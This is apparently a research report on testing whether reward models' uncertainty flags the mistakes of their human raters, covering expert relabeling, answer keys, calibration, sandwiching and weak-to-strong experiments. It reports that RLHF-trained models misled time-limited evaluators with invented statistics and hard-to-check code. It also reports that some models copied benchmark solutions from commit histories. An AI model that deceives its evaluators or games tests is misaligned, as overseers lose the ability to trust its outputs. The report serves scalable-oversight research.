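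Averaging more raters would make the label more stable but wouldn't show which raters are right. The average of the three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.53, and by the standard formula an average of nine would exceed 0.75. But the larger average would be a precise estimate of the mix of views among psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues point out that an average can match a standard that none of the raters holds.

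### How to adjudicate

In adjudication, an expert or panel reviews a disputed comparison and decides on a label. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this could have resolved their psychiatrists' disputes. They argue that agreement reached through longer discussion might only reflect pressure to conform, and that a ruling on boundaries would require one psychiatrist to give up a defensible clinical standard. As one of the psychiatrists put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The study did not try adjudication, so the argument is untested, and three raters are too few to show how common such disputes are. The argument is persuasive for disputes about boundaries, but much less so for questions such as whether two drugs interact.

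The adjudicator can use the written reasons to tell these cases apart. If one expert cites a drug interaction that the others overlooked, the adjudicator can look it up and correct the label. If the experts read an ambiguous prompt in different ways, neither answer is wrong, and a soft label or a tie is more accurate than picking a winner. If they accept the same facts but apply different standards, the adjudicator should leave the labels as they are, whether or not such value questions have a true answer.

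The adjudicator must remain as blind as the original experts. The experimenter should report results separately for comparisons the experts agreed on from the start and for those that needed a ruling. If a signal does well only on adjudicated labels, the adjudicator's judgment may be responsible.

Keeping the original labels lets other researchers check all this. Jha could not compare annotator pools in two further datasets, because one had a single participant per conversation and the other, HelpSteer2, had been released with the scores already averaged. Zhang and colleagues were later able to publish HelpSteer2's individual annotations, with the support of its creators, only because someone had kept them.

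### What a pass or a failure shows

The strongest evidence comes from comparisons on which the laypeople were unanimous and the experts reversed them. When laypeople split seven to three, a reward model can learn from the split that the comparison is doubtful, so its uncertainty may be high where they erred even without any knowledge of the subject. Unanimous mistakes provide no split to learn from, so if the model is more uncertain about them than about comparisons it judged correctly, its uncertainty must reflect something other than disagreement among its raters.

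A pass is therefore evidence that the uncertainty signal detects errors that experts can catch but lay raters can't. Unlike a gold-model experiment, expert relabeling can also reveal that a signal detects the model's own mistakes but misses those the model learned from people. If the experts' labels are sound and the sample includes enough comparisons on which the model is confident, a failure means that a developer can't rely on low uncertainty in that subject, even where a specialist could have pointed out the error.

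The result does not extend to questions that the experts get wrong, since their mistakes count as truth in the test. A signal may also do worse on those questions. If it detects lay mistakes because the underlying language model was trained on medical textbooks, that training will not help on a question that no physician can answer.

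## Testing on mathematics and code with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often replace a panel of experts in determining whether an answer is correct. It costs almost nothing to run, and it works even on problems the raters could not have solved.

The simplest checker is an answer key. A program extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the stored one. This works for problems with one short answer, but it doesn't check the steps leading to that answer. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so they check only a sample of the program's behavior. A formal proof checker confirms that every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean follows from the axioms and the steps before it.

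### Building pairs that differ in correctness

Testing a reward model on comparisons requires pairs of answers to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built such pairs from five public benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. They took up to 500 problems from each benchmark, had four language models each answer every problem 32 times, and checked the answers with the benchmark's own key or tests. They discarded most problems on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, then drew five pairs from each remaining problem.

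Both answers in a pair come from the same language model, so they share its style, and the errors are ones it makes naturally. If a strong model had written the correct answers and a weak model the incorrect ones, a reward model could have scored well by favoring the stronger model's style.

Even when both answers come from one model, they can differ in length. In Frick and colleagues' results, a baseline that chose by length alone picked the correct answer in 50% of pairs on MATH, a set of competition problems, but in only 31% on the programming benchmark MBPP-Plus. Reversing its choices on MBPP-Plus would give about 69%, higher than 14 of the 15 reward models and AI judges in the same table. Length can also make an uncertainty signal look better than it is. If a reward model favors long answers, its errors will cluster where the correct answer is much shorter, and a signal that responds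 to the difference in length will predict those errors even if it reflects nothing else about the code.

The experimenter can prevent this by pairing each correct answer with an incorrect one of nearly the same length, and by making the longer answer correct in half the pairs. A problem with 16 correct and 16 incorrect answers has 256 possible pairs, so close matches should be easy to find. Baselines that use only length or formatting should then score close to 50%.

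Matching pairs on length and formatting removes some of the rater errors that the test is meant to study, because these features also mislead raters. The experimenter should therefore report results on both matched pairs, which show whether uncertainty reflects knowledge of the subject, and unmatched pairs, which are closer to what the reward model will score in use.

Discarding the hardest problems has a similar drawback, since raters probably make the most errors on them. Frick and colleagues discarded them partly because a model can guess the correct multiple-choice answer even when its reasoning is nonsensical. Free-form answers are much harder to guess, so an experimenter who uses them can keep the hard problems and sample more answers to each. If a language model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 48% in 32 attempts and 98% in 200.

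*Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models on RewardMATH, a benchmark that sets one correct solution against nine incorrect ones. Among the ordinary trained reward models it lists, the best ranked the correct solution first on 37% of problems, and four did worse than the 10% expected by chance. The test is hard because a model fails a problem if it overrates even one wrong solution. A model that preferred the correct solution to each wrong one with an independent probability of 90% would rank it first on only 39% of problems. The published figures measure only accuracy, but RewardMATH would be a good place to check whether the gap between the two highest scores is small when the top solution is wrong, because best-of-N sampling can also fail through a single overrated solution.

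### Training on labels from people without the key

The design requires reference labels from a checker and training labels from raters who did not have the answer key. Most studies that use checkable answers do not meet the second requirement. If the checker also supplies the training labels, there are no rater errors to study, and the test shows only whether the reward model stays calibrated when conditions change, such as from easier problems to harder ones.

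The labels used to train process reward models illustrate the difficulty. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* describes three sources: human experts, repeated completions checked against the correct answer, and a language model acting as a judge. Experts can usually follow the solution, and the completions depend on the answer key. A language model that judges without the key makes real errors, so its labels would qualify, but it may miss different things than people do. Du and colleagues also use the key in training, sorting a model's solutions into correct and incorrect ones and training the model to prefer the correct ones.

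A test that meets the condition would take five steps:

1. Choose problems that have a checker but that the raters often misjudge.
2. Build pairs as described above and keep the checker's verdicts hidden.
3. Ask raters who don't have the key which solution in each pair is correct.
4. Train the reward model on their choices alone.
5. On new problems, record the raters' choices, the model's choices and its uncertainty, and then compare all three with the checker's verdicts.

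The raters' choices in the last step show which of the model's mistakes it learned from them and which it made by itself. If raters pick the wrong solution in 30% of pairs, about 1,300 pairs will contain 385 rater errors. Expert relabeling would need about 4,300 pairs to find as many if experts reversed 9% of the labels. With checkable answers, the only large expense is the raters' time. The next section covers ways to make raters err, such as giving them only a few minutes to judge a program.

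A cheaper version of this experiment could use existing data. Besides its correctness pairs, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues includes 16,038 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbot answers. Of the prompts, 2,564 involve mathematics. An experimenter could train a reward model on these votes and test its uncertainty on the correctness pairs. The users presumably had no answer key, although some will have known the answer to their own question. Nobody voted on the correctness pairs, so this version could not show whether the model inherited its mistakes from the voters.

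Information from answer keys can also reach the reward model through the language model it starts from. Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning against answer keys and unit tests. A reward model built on one of them may recognize the raters' mistakes because the language model learned correct methods from that training. If its uncertainty passes the test, the reward model has still detected errors beyond the raters' competence, but that training wouldn't be available in subjects without checkers. Repeating the test with a starting model that never had such training would show how much the result depends on it.

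### Process reward models overestimate success

Park and colleagues tested whether the scores that process reward models give each step of a solution match the probability that a language model continuing from that step will reach the correct final answer. They had a language model write eight solutions to each problem. They then cut each solution off after every step and generated eight completions from each cut. They estimated the true chance of success as the share of completions that matched the answer key.

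They fine-tuned their main process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on completions for 500 problems from the MATH training set. They tested it on MATH500, which contains other problems from the same source, and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The table gives Brier scores for each of the six language models that wrote the solutions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the reward model's score and the estimated chance of success.

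| Language model writing the solutions | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME 2024–25, before | AIME 2024–25, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

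Before calibration, the error was larger on AIME than on MATH500 for every language model except Llama-3.2-1B. Overestimates accounted for 71% to 92% of the Brier score on MATH500 and 97% to 99% on AIME. Sampling noise explains little of this error, because estimating a chance of success from eight completions adds at most 0.031 to the Brier score.

The target in this experiment is a generator's future success rather than the correctness of a finished answer. Suppose the first three steps of a solution are right, and a large language model would finish it correctly 80% of the time but a small one only 10% of the time. A process reward model given only the steps has to assign both cases the same score. A score of 0.8 would be accurate for the large model but far too high for the small one, even if the reward model assessed the steps correctly. The score can also be too low when a generator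 corrects an early mistake.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* separates process reward models that predict eventual success from those that look for errors in the steps, and it puts the work behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in the second group. Some of the overestimation therefore comes from treating a judgment of the steps so far as a forecast of eventual success. To test competence beyond the raters', the experimenter should use only the score after the last step, when the answer is either right or wrong and no later steps can change it.

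Park and colleagues calibrated the model by training it to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the chance of success. Standard methods such as temperature scaling apply one adjustment to every score, which works if all the scores are too high in a similar way. These methods often failed on AIME, where the right correction varied from problem to problem.

The low Brier scores on AIME after calibration don't show that the calibrated model can tell which attempts will succeed, because successes were so rare. Llama-3.2-1B solved an AIME problem on only 0.4% of attempts, so a model that always predicted a zero chance of success would have a Brier score of roughly 0.004 or less. The calibrated model scored 0.003.

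Some confident errors appear to have remained after calibration. Expected calibration error on AIME was below 0.10 for all six language models, but average calibration error, which weights every confidence bin equally however few items it holds, still ranged from 0.13 to 0.40. This is probably because most partial solutions fall in the lowest bins, where the calibrated model is accurate, while the few it scores highly still succeed much less often than predicted. Those overestimates would affect a developer who acts on high scores.

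Overestimation leads to too few attempts when a developer uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate. With a limit of 64 attempts per MATH500 problem, the uncalibrated scores led to an average of about one. Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of the problems this way, compared with 48% when it used all 64 attempts. With calibrated scores, it used 64% of the allowed attempts and solved 46%.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaces quantile regression with optimal transport, a mathematical method for mapping one probability distribution onto another. The transport map keeps quantiles in order, whereas predicting them separately can put the 90% quantile below the 50% one. It also gives any quantile without retraining. On AIME, the method lowered the Brier score by an average of 66%, compared with 47% for the paper's version of quantile regression.

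Two details weaken that comparison. Ma and colleagues scored the mean of the transport prediction against the median of the regression prediction, and the Brier score favors means. Large percentage gains can also start from a very poor baseline. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the Brier score fell from 0.716 to 0.295. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, this language model solved 14% of AIME problems per attempt, so predicting 14% for every partial solution would score roughly 0.12 or less. The uncalibrated score of 0.716 is also far above the 0.414 in the table for the same reward model and language model, so the two papers' results are not comparable. The transport method also depends on the reward model already ranking solutions well. With a different process reward model, ReasonEval-7B, it worsened the Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

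In both papers, the calibration labels came from the answer key, so they contain no rater errors. The results therefore show how well confidence trained on checked answers carries over to a harder set of problems.

### Confidence in finished answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested confidence in finished answers. The paper comes from FuturixAI, the company that built the model it evaluates, and its reinforcement-learning results rest on a single random seed. The model reads a problem and a solution and outputs a probability that the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor then adjusted this probability with Platt scaling,

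r = σ(a × logit(p) + b), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

They set a to 1.036 and b to −0.556 using 1,024 answers to MATH problems, labeled with the answer key, and kept both values fixed afterwards. With these values, a raw probability of 0.90 becomes 0.85.

They next used r as the reward for training a small language model and compared it with the answer key on every answer the model produced during training. This is a better test than a fixed benchmark because training changes the model's answers and could produce ones that r overrates. On the full training set, expected calibration error was 0.074, and the average reward stayed slightly below the true accuracy throughout.

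The result was worse on 1,758 hard problems, chosen because the language model had solved them in at most three of eight attempts. The mean stated probability was 0.28, but 17% of the answers were correct. AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was still 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, the model accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were so common, about four in ten accepted answers were wrong.

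A change in the share of correct answers can produce this kind of overconfidence. Of the answers used to set a and b, 36% were correct. If only that share had changed, to 17%, Bayes' rule would require lowering every logit by ln(0.36/0.64) − ln(0.17/0.83), or about 1.0, which turns a stated probability of 0.50 into 0.27. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the two constants on about a hundred labeled hard answers. That takes little work when an answer key exists, but there would be no labels for questions that nobody can check.

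The unadjusted model's high confidence was also more reliable in some subjects than in others. Among answers to which it gave more than 0.9, 94% were correct on the general-knowledge benchmark and 87% on MATH, but only 76% on graduate-level science and 74% on code. The science figure is based on only 49 answers, so its margin of error is about 12 points. The code figure is based on 487 of 1,024 answers, so about one in eight of all code answers was a confident error. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that reads code without running it cannot identify the unusual input on which a hidden test will fail.

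They also tested a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, which is closer to the subject of this report. Its raw scores, converted to probabilities, averaged 0.90 on answers of which 47% were correct. The level of a single Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so that gap isn't a fair measure of the model's confidence. After calibration on 100 labels, its Brier score was 0.217. Stating 47% for every answer would give 0.249, so the scores carried some information about correctness. But the preference labels had passed through a large curation process that combined human and AI judgments, so this result doesn't show how a reward model trained only on the judgments of people without the answer key would do.

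### When the checker is wrong

Suppose a reward model is wrong on 5% of the items on which it is confident, and the checker is independently wrong on 5% of the same items. The checker will mark the model wrong whenever exactly one of them has made a mistake:

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%.

Half of the reward model's apparent confident errors are actually errors by the checker. On another 0.25% of items, the model and the checker are both wrong. Because only two verdicts are possible, they agree, and the error goes unnoticed.

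If m is the model's true error rate and c is the checker's, the observed rate is m + c − 2mc. The better the model is, the more the checker's errors dominate. With m at 1% and c at 5%, the observed rate is 5.9%, and the checker is responsible for 84% of the apparent errors. An experimenter who knows c can recover the true rate from

m = (observed rate − c) / (1 − 2c).

But the result is sensitive to c. An observed rate of 9.5% implies a true rate of 6.9% if c is 3%, and 2.9% if c is 7%.

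When an answer marked correct is paired with one marked wrong, most checker errors create a tie. If 5% of the answers marked correct are really wrong, and 5% of those marked wrong are correct, then 9.5% of pairs contain two correct or two incorrect answers, while only 0.25% have their labels reversed. Like ties between equally good answers, these ties make a reward model's uncertainty look more useful for finding errors than it is.

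Real checkers can be much less reliable than 95%. SWE-bench Pro is a coding benchmark built from past changes to software projects. A submission passes if it satisfies the tests for a new feature without breaking existing functions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the replacement for that older benchmark, whose problems had leaked into training data.

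Later that year, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

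Some flaws make a reward model look worse than it is, and others make it look better. Overly strict tests require details that the task never mentioned, so they reject code that works. A reward model that confidently prefers such code is then marked wrong. Tests with low coverage check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete code can pass, and a reward model that confidently approves it is marked right. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%.

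Low coverage is the more dangerous flaw in a safety test. It also makes the assumption of independent errors doubtful, because a reward model could easily fail to account for the same unusual inputs that the test author overlooked.

The audit's figures show that passes on broken tasks are common. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers left only 482 tasks unchallenged, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. The audit could also have missed broken tasks, because the engineers reviewed only the ones the filter had flagged. It does not mean that 30% of the benchmark's verdicts are wrong, since flawed tests can still judge many submissions correctly.

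A model can also pass a test by copying the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories. Similarly, a reward model that saw the official solution in training may recognize the correct answer without being able to judge it. Using problems written after the reward model's training data were collected avoids this.

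The experimenter can measure the checker's error rate by having specialists inspect a stratified sample of its verdicts, including verdicts that agree with a confident reward model.

### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

A correct final answer doesn't show whether the solution was sound or lucky. If a language model solves 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will get 20% + 80%/4 = 40% right, and half of its correct answers will be guesses. In a free-form solution, two errors can also cancel out. A reward model that prefers careful reasoning with a slip in the last line over a lucky guess will be marked wrong, although a teacher might agree with it.

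Whether an answer key is the right reference depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the reward model's uncertainty tracks the correctness of final answers, the key is the right reference, and the raters' instructions should ask only which final answer is correct. If the claim is about the quality of the reasoning, the experimenter also has to check the steps, because the key covers only final answers.

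Agnihotri and Kapoor used the answer key to check steps indirectly. Their model marked the first faulty step in 800 failed solutions. The language model then tried to finish each solution from just before that step and from just after it. It succeeded on 13.3% of attempts from before the step and 6.9% from after, while a step chosen at random made almost no difference (9.1% and 9.7%). The flagged steps therefore tended to lower the chance of a correct answer. Four attempts from each point are too few to confirm an individual step, and the method misses faulty reasoning that doesn't lower that chance.

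### How far formal proofs can go

A formal proof checker has neither of these weaknesses. It accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a lucky answer cannot pass and no case goes untested. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the proof. The first proof of the four-color theorem, in 1976, used a computer to examine more cases than people could verify by hand, and a formal proof checker later confirmed the theorem. Someone must translate an ordinary written proof into a formal language before a proof checker can check it.

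An experimenter could use formal proofs to label statements that even specialists could not judge reliably. Each comparison would contain two precise mathematical statements that look equally plausible, such as a bound and a slightly stronger bound, with a formal proof that the first is true and the second is false. Raters would choose the statement they believe without seeing the proofs, and the reward model would train on their choices. The experimenter would then use the proofs to identify the raters' and the model's errors. The model would pass the test if its uncertainty was high on the mistakes the raters shared. Expert relabeling cannot provide this test, because experts might make the same mistakes.

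A formal proof takes the test beyond human raters only in a narrow sense, because it settles only whether a formal statement follows from the axioms. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the question the raters saw, and a mistranslation would make the reference label wrong even if the proof is sound. A failed proof attempt leaves the label undetermined, since the statement may be true but hard to prove. The sample can therefore include only statements that a person or program has proved or refuted, which excludes the hardest questions in mathematics.

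## Giving raters a known handicap

Checkable answers are useful in this kind of test only if the raters make mistakes, which an experimenter can cause by withholding time or information. Raters might get three minutes to read a long report, or see only a summary of it. The reward model trains on their labels. The reference label is the answer that people or a checker give without this handicap.

This design gives the experimenter more control over the cause of the errors than expert relabeling does. Physicians and laypeople differ in training and taste as well as knowledge. If the experimenter draws all the raters from one pool and randomly assigns some of them the handicap, the handicap is the only systematic difference between the two sets of labels.

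### The sandwiching proposal

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed to "sandwich" a model between people less capable than it at some task and people more capable. Researchers would look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. Her main example was health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about illness that it could plausibly advise people better than strangers on Reddit would, so internet users could be the less capable group and doctors the more capable one. Samuel Bowman and colleagues developed the proposal into an experimental design in 2022.

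Cotra wanted to improve the training signal. A test of uncertainty uses the same three layers but leaves the less capable raters without help, because it needs their mistakes. In the comments on her post, Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts and their data should stay out of training entirely, and a test of uncertainty needs the same rule.

The reward model must also be able to judge more accurately than its raters. If raters judge a summary without seeing the document, the model must receive the document, or it will have the same handicap and no basis for assigning uncertainty to their labels. The experimenter can check whether the model is capable of greater accuracy by training a second reward model on labels from raters without the handicap. If that model is no more accurate than the handicapped raters, the task is too hard for it, and the experimenter would learn little from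 a failed uncertainty test.

### What each handicap does to the labels

Another commenter on Cotra's post suggested taking people who can do the task and giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts. Raters can also lack tools, expertise or capability. The errors in the table are expectations, and the work described below offers much evidence only for the first row.

| Missing | Example | Likely errors |
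|---|---|---|
| Time | ten minutes to judge a program | guesses, and approval of flaws that take long to find |
| Source text | a summary without the document | approval of plausible claims that the document contradicts |
| Tools | code that raters can read but not run | approval of code that looks right and fails when run |
| Expertise | a medical answer judged by laypeople | trust in tone, and misconceptions that many laypeople share |
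| Capability | labels from a small language model | errors that may not resemble human ones |

How raters err depends a lot on whether they know what information they lack. Someone who judges a summary without seeing the document knows the summary might be wrong, and may guess. Laypeople who have never heard that "emphysema" names two conditions don't know they should doubt their answer, so they are more likely to err in the same direction.

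An experimenter can imitate unnoticed gaps in raters' knowledge by withholding information without telling them. Suppose a report recommends a drug in its second section but withdraws the recommendation for older patients in its ninth section. If raters get the report without the ninth section and with no sign that anything is missing, they will mostly approve a summary that recommends the drug to everyone. The experimenter knows exactly which answers the cut affects and can tell the raters about it afterwards.

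An experimenter can give raters back time, text or tools more easily than expertise, so raters from the same pool can supply the informed labels. But no one should judge the same item twice, because the first verdict may influence the second.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

In 2024, Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes for a passage and ten for a program. The outputs they evaluated came from language models with 7 billion parameters, which are now long out of date. The passages, each roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The language model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. The programming problems came from the APPS dataset, and evaluators could run the programs on their own test cases.

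The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. The paper's abstract reports that this rate rose after RLHF by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. Both figures are percentage points, so the relative increases are much larger.

| Task and reward used in RLHF | Before | After | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
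| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| APPS, two simplest unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

These rates cover only questions that the language model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The sampling plan provided about 100 such questions in each set-up, so the margin of error on each rise is roughly 13 points or more.

Lower effort does not explain the rise in error rates. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people do not explain the rise either.

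The outputs had changed in ways that made errors harder for a hurried reader to catch. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code wrote tests instead, and some wrong programs passed all of them. On questions about the passages, the language model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments.

The study shows that raters with a known handicap make many errors, and that RLHF can make those errors more frequent. It does not test reward-model uncertainty, and these raters never labeled the data for a reward model. One QuALITY reward model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The APPS reward did not come from a trained model.

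Most of what a test of uncertainty would need already exists, though, including the reference labels. The reward model for the QuALITY task was trained on 8,525 examples. Labeling that many under the time limit would cost between $13,000 and $26,000 at the rates the evaluators earned, which were $1.50 for a wrong judgment and $3 for a correct one.

### Small models as handicapped raters

A small language model can replace the human rater at almost no cost. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* introduced a measure for such experiments, the performance gap recovered (PGR). It compares the accuracies of the weak supervisor, a strong student trained on the supervisor's labels, and a ceiling model that is the same size as the student but trained on true labels.

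PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling model 70% and the student 61%, PGR is 10%. PGR was about that low in the experiments on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, and it almost never exceeded 20%. By contrast, on ordinary language tasks GPT-4 often recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2.

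Two changes raised PGR on the reward data to between 30% and 40%. One was to train the student first on the text of the answers, ignoring which answer people preferred. The other was to stop the reward training when accuracy peaked. Finding that peak requires the true labels, so a developer without them could not do this.

PGR measures accuracy, and students with the same accuracy can make very different kinds of errors. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 400 of 1,000 comparisons and the student on 390. The student may have copied 380 mistakes and added 10 of its own, or copied 250 and added 140. Ensemble disagreement is much more likely to flag the added mistakes than the copied ones, so it could work well in the second case and fail almost completely in the first.

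In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once, apparently because it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. If so, the comparisons on which a reward model changes its choice late in training may be the ones its raters got wrong, which is worth testing. The paper leaves open whether anyone can reliably estimate the student's error without labels.

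Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, asked whether the student's advantage survives a change of dataset. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small model on the original labels for half of the training data, then used it to relabel the other half for a larger student model. The pairs were Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models of 1.7 and 8 billion. They tested each student on new comparisons from its own dataset and from the other two in its category.

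The results are less bleak than the title suggests. With plain training on the small model's labels, the student beat its supervisor in 9 of 12 tests on the dataset it was trained on and in 22 of 24 on other datasets, sometimes by very little. The average gap between the student and a model trained on the test dataset's original labels grew from 1.01 percentage points on the student's own dataset to 6.37 on the others. Only 1.15 of those 6.37 points came from the weak labels. The other 5.22 remained when the student was trained on the original labels, so they came from the change of dataset.

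Results vary a lot around the average. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on weak labels from one dataset, HelpSteer3, got 54.4% of comparisons right on another, Anthropic Helpful, which is not far above chance. The same model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels got 61.0%, 6.6 points higher.

The study also shows that a smaller model is not always handicapped. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the harmlessness datasets, the small and large Qwen models trained on original labels differed in accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Because PGR is calculated by dividing by this gap, one training method had a PGR of 1,537.5%. A test of uncertainty on that pair would have almost no handicap to detect.

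Neither study reports an uncertainty measure. Their reference labels are also preferences, mostly from people, though UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4's ratings. Le and colleagues trained the student on the supervisor's probabilities instead of its choices, so when the supervisor gives 55% to a wrong answer, the student's training target includes that uncertainty. People who label comparisons usually record only a choice, so an experiment that simulates them should convert each probability into a single choice before training.

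### Comparing a handicapped model with an informed one

Training two reward models could separate the effect of the handicap from the difficulty of the questions. Both start from the same language model and are trained on the same comparisons, but one is trained on handicapped labels and the other on informed labels. The experimenter then takes held-out comparisons that have both labels and measures how much higher each model's average uncertainty is where the handicap changed the label than where the two labels agree.

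The informed model has precedents, although they concern other questions. Le and colleagues used one to separate the damage done by weak labels from that done by changing datasets. Wen and colleagues repeated RLHF with correctness as the reward, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had originally.

In the invented results below, uncertainty is one minus the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. The handicap changed 300 of 1,000 labels.

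| Training labels | Handicap did not change the label | Handicap changed the label | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Handicapped, outcome A | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Handicapped, outcome B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Handicapped, outcome C | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

The informed model never trained on a handicapped label, so its uncertainty can only have risen by 0.06 because these comparisons are harder, for models as well as for people. In outcome A, the handicapped model's uncertainty rises by 0.07, so nearly all of that rise reflects difficulty rather than the handicap. Without the informed model, the experimenter would have seen uncertainty rise by a third on the raters' mistakes and probably declared success.

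The signal in outcome A still has some use. A developer who sends uncertain comparisons to a better judge will catch some of the raters' mistakes on hard questions. The developer would miss mistakes on questions like the one about emphysema, which laypeople get wrong even though the answer is in any textbook.

In outcome B, the handicapped labels account for 0.12 of the rise, and the signal does respond to the handicap. The most interesting explanation is that the labels conflict with information already in the language model. A less interesting one is that handicapped raters disagreed with each other on these comparisons and the reward model learned to predict disagreement. As with expert relabeling, mistakes that the raters made unanimously would distinguish these explanations. Outcome C is dangerous because the reward model is most confident where its raters were wrong.

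A difference as small as the one in outcome A could easily be noise. Let d be the handicapped model's uncertainty on a comparison minus the informed model's, with standard deviation s. The difference between the two rises has a standard error of

s × √(1/300 + 1/700).

If s is 0.12, the standard error is 0.008 and the 95% margin is ±0.016, so the gap of 0.01 in outcome A is compatible with no effect. The formula accounts only for variation from sampling comparisons. A second training run with another seed might give a different gap, so the experimenter should train several models on each set of labels.

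The two models may also spread their uncertainties over different ranges. Handicapped labels are less consistent, which pushes all the probabilities toward 0.5 and can shrink or stretch a rise in uncertainty. The experimenter can avoid this problem by using AUROC to measure how well each model's uncertainty separates the comparisons with changed labels from the rest, then comparing the two scores.

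A third reward model would help separate the effect of the number of mistakes from the effect of their pattern. It would train on informed labels with 30% flipped at random, the same share that the handicap changed. If its uncertainty rises as much as the handicapped model's, the uncertainty is responding to noisy labels in general.

Cotra expected methods that work for people at several levels of capability to keep working when a model slightly surpasses the best of them. An experimenter could test how the signal changes with the size of the handicap by giving different groups of raters thirty, ten and three minutes. If the extra rise shrinks as raters get less time, the signal gets worse as the gap in competence widens, and there is little reason to trust it across an even wider gap.

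### Whether artificial mistakes resemble real ones

An artificial handicap may produce a different kind of error from real ignorance. A rater who runs out of time may guess, while real ignorance tends to lead many raters to the same wrong answer.

Labels from pairs of handicapped raters can show whether the errors are shared. Take the comparisons that one rater got wrong, and see how often a second rater, working independently, got them wrong too. If q is the chance that a rater errs on a given comparison, that share is

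average of q² / average of q.

If raters do at least as well as guessing on every comparison, the chance q that a rater errs on a given comparison is at most one half, and so is the share of one rater's errors that a second rater also makes. Suppose each rater errs on 30% of comparisons. If they know the answer to 40% and guess independently on the other 60%, both are wrong on 15%, so the share is one half. If both are wrong on 24%, the share is 80%, which is more than guessing can produce.

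The false-positive rates that Wen and colleagues report also suggest that evaluators under a time limit shared errors in at least one case. QuALITY evaluators chose between two answers, so guessing would have led them to accept about half of the wrong ones. After RLHF they accepted 65% to 70%, even though an evaluator who picked "not sure" counted as rejecting the answer. More of them also accepted wrong answers with full confidence than before RLHF. The rates before RLHF were 41% and 47%, which guessing could have produced. A time limit can therefore lead to shared errors, but perhaps only when optimization has already made the outputs persuasive. An experimenter who wants such errors should include those outputs in the training comparisons.

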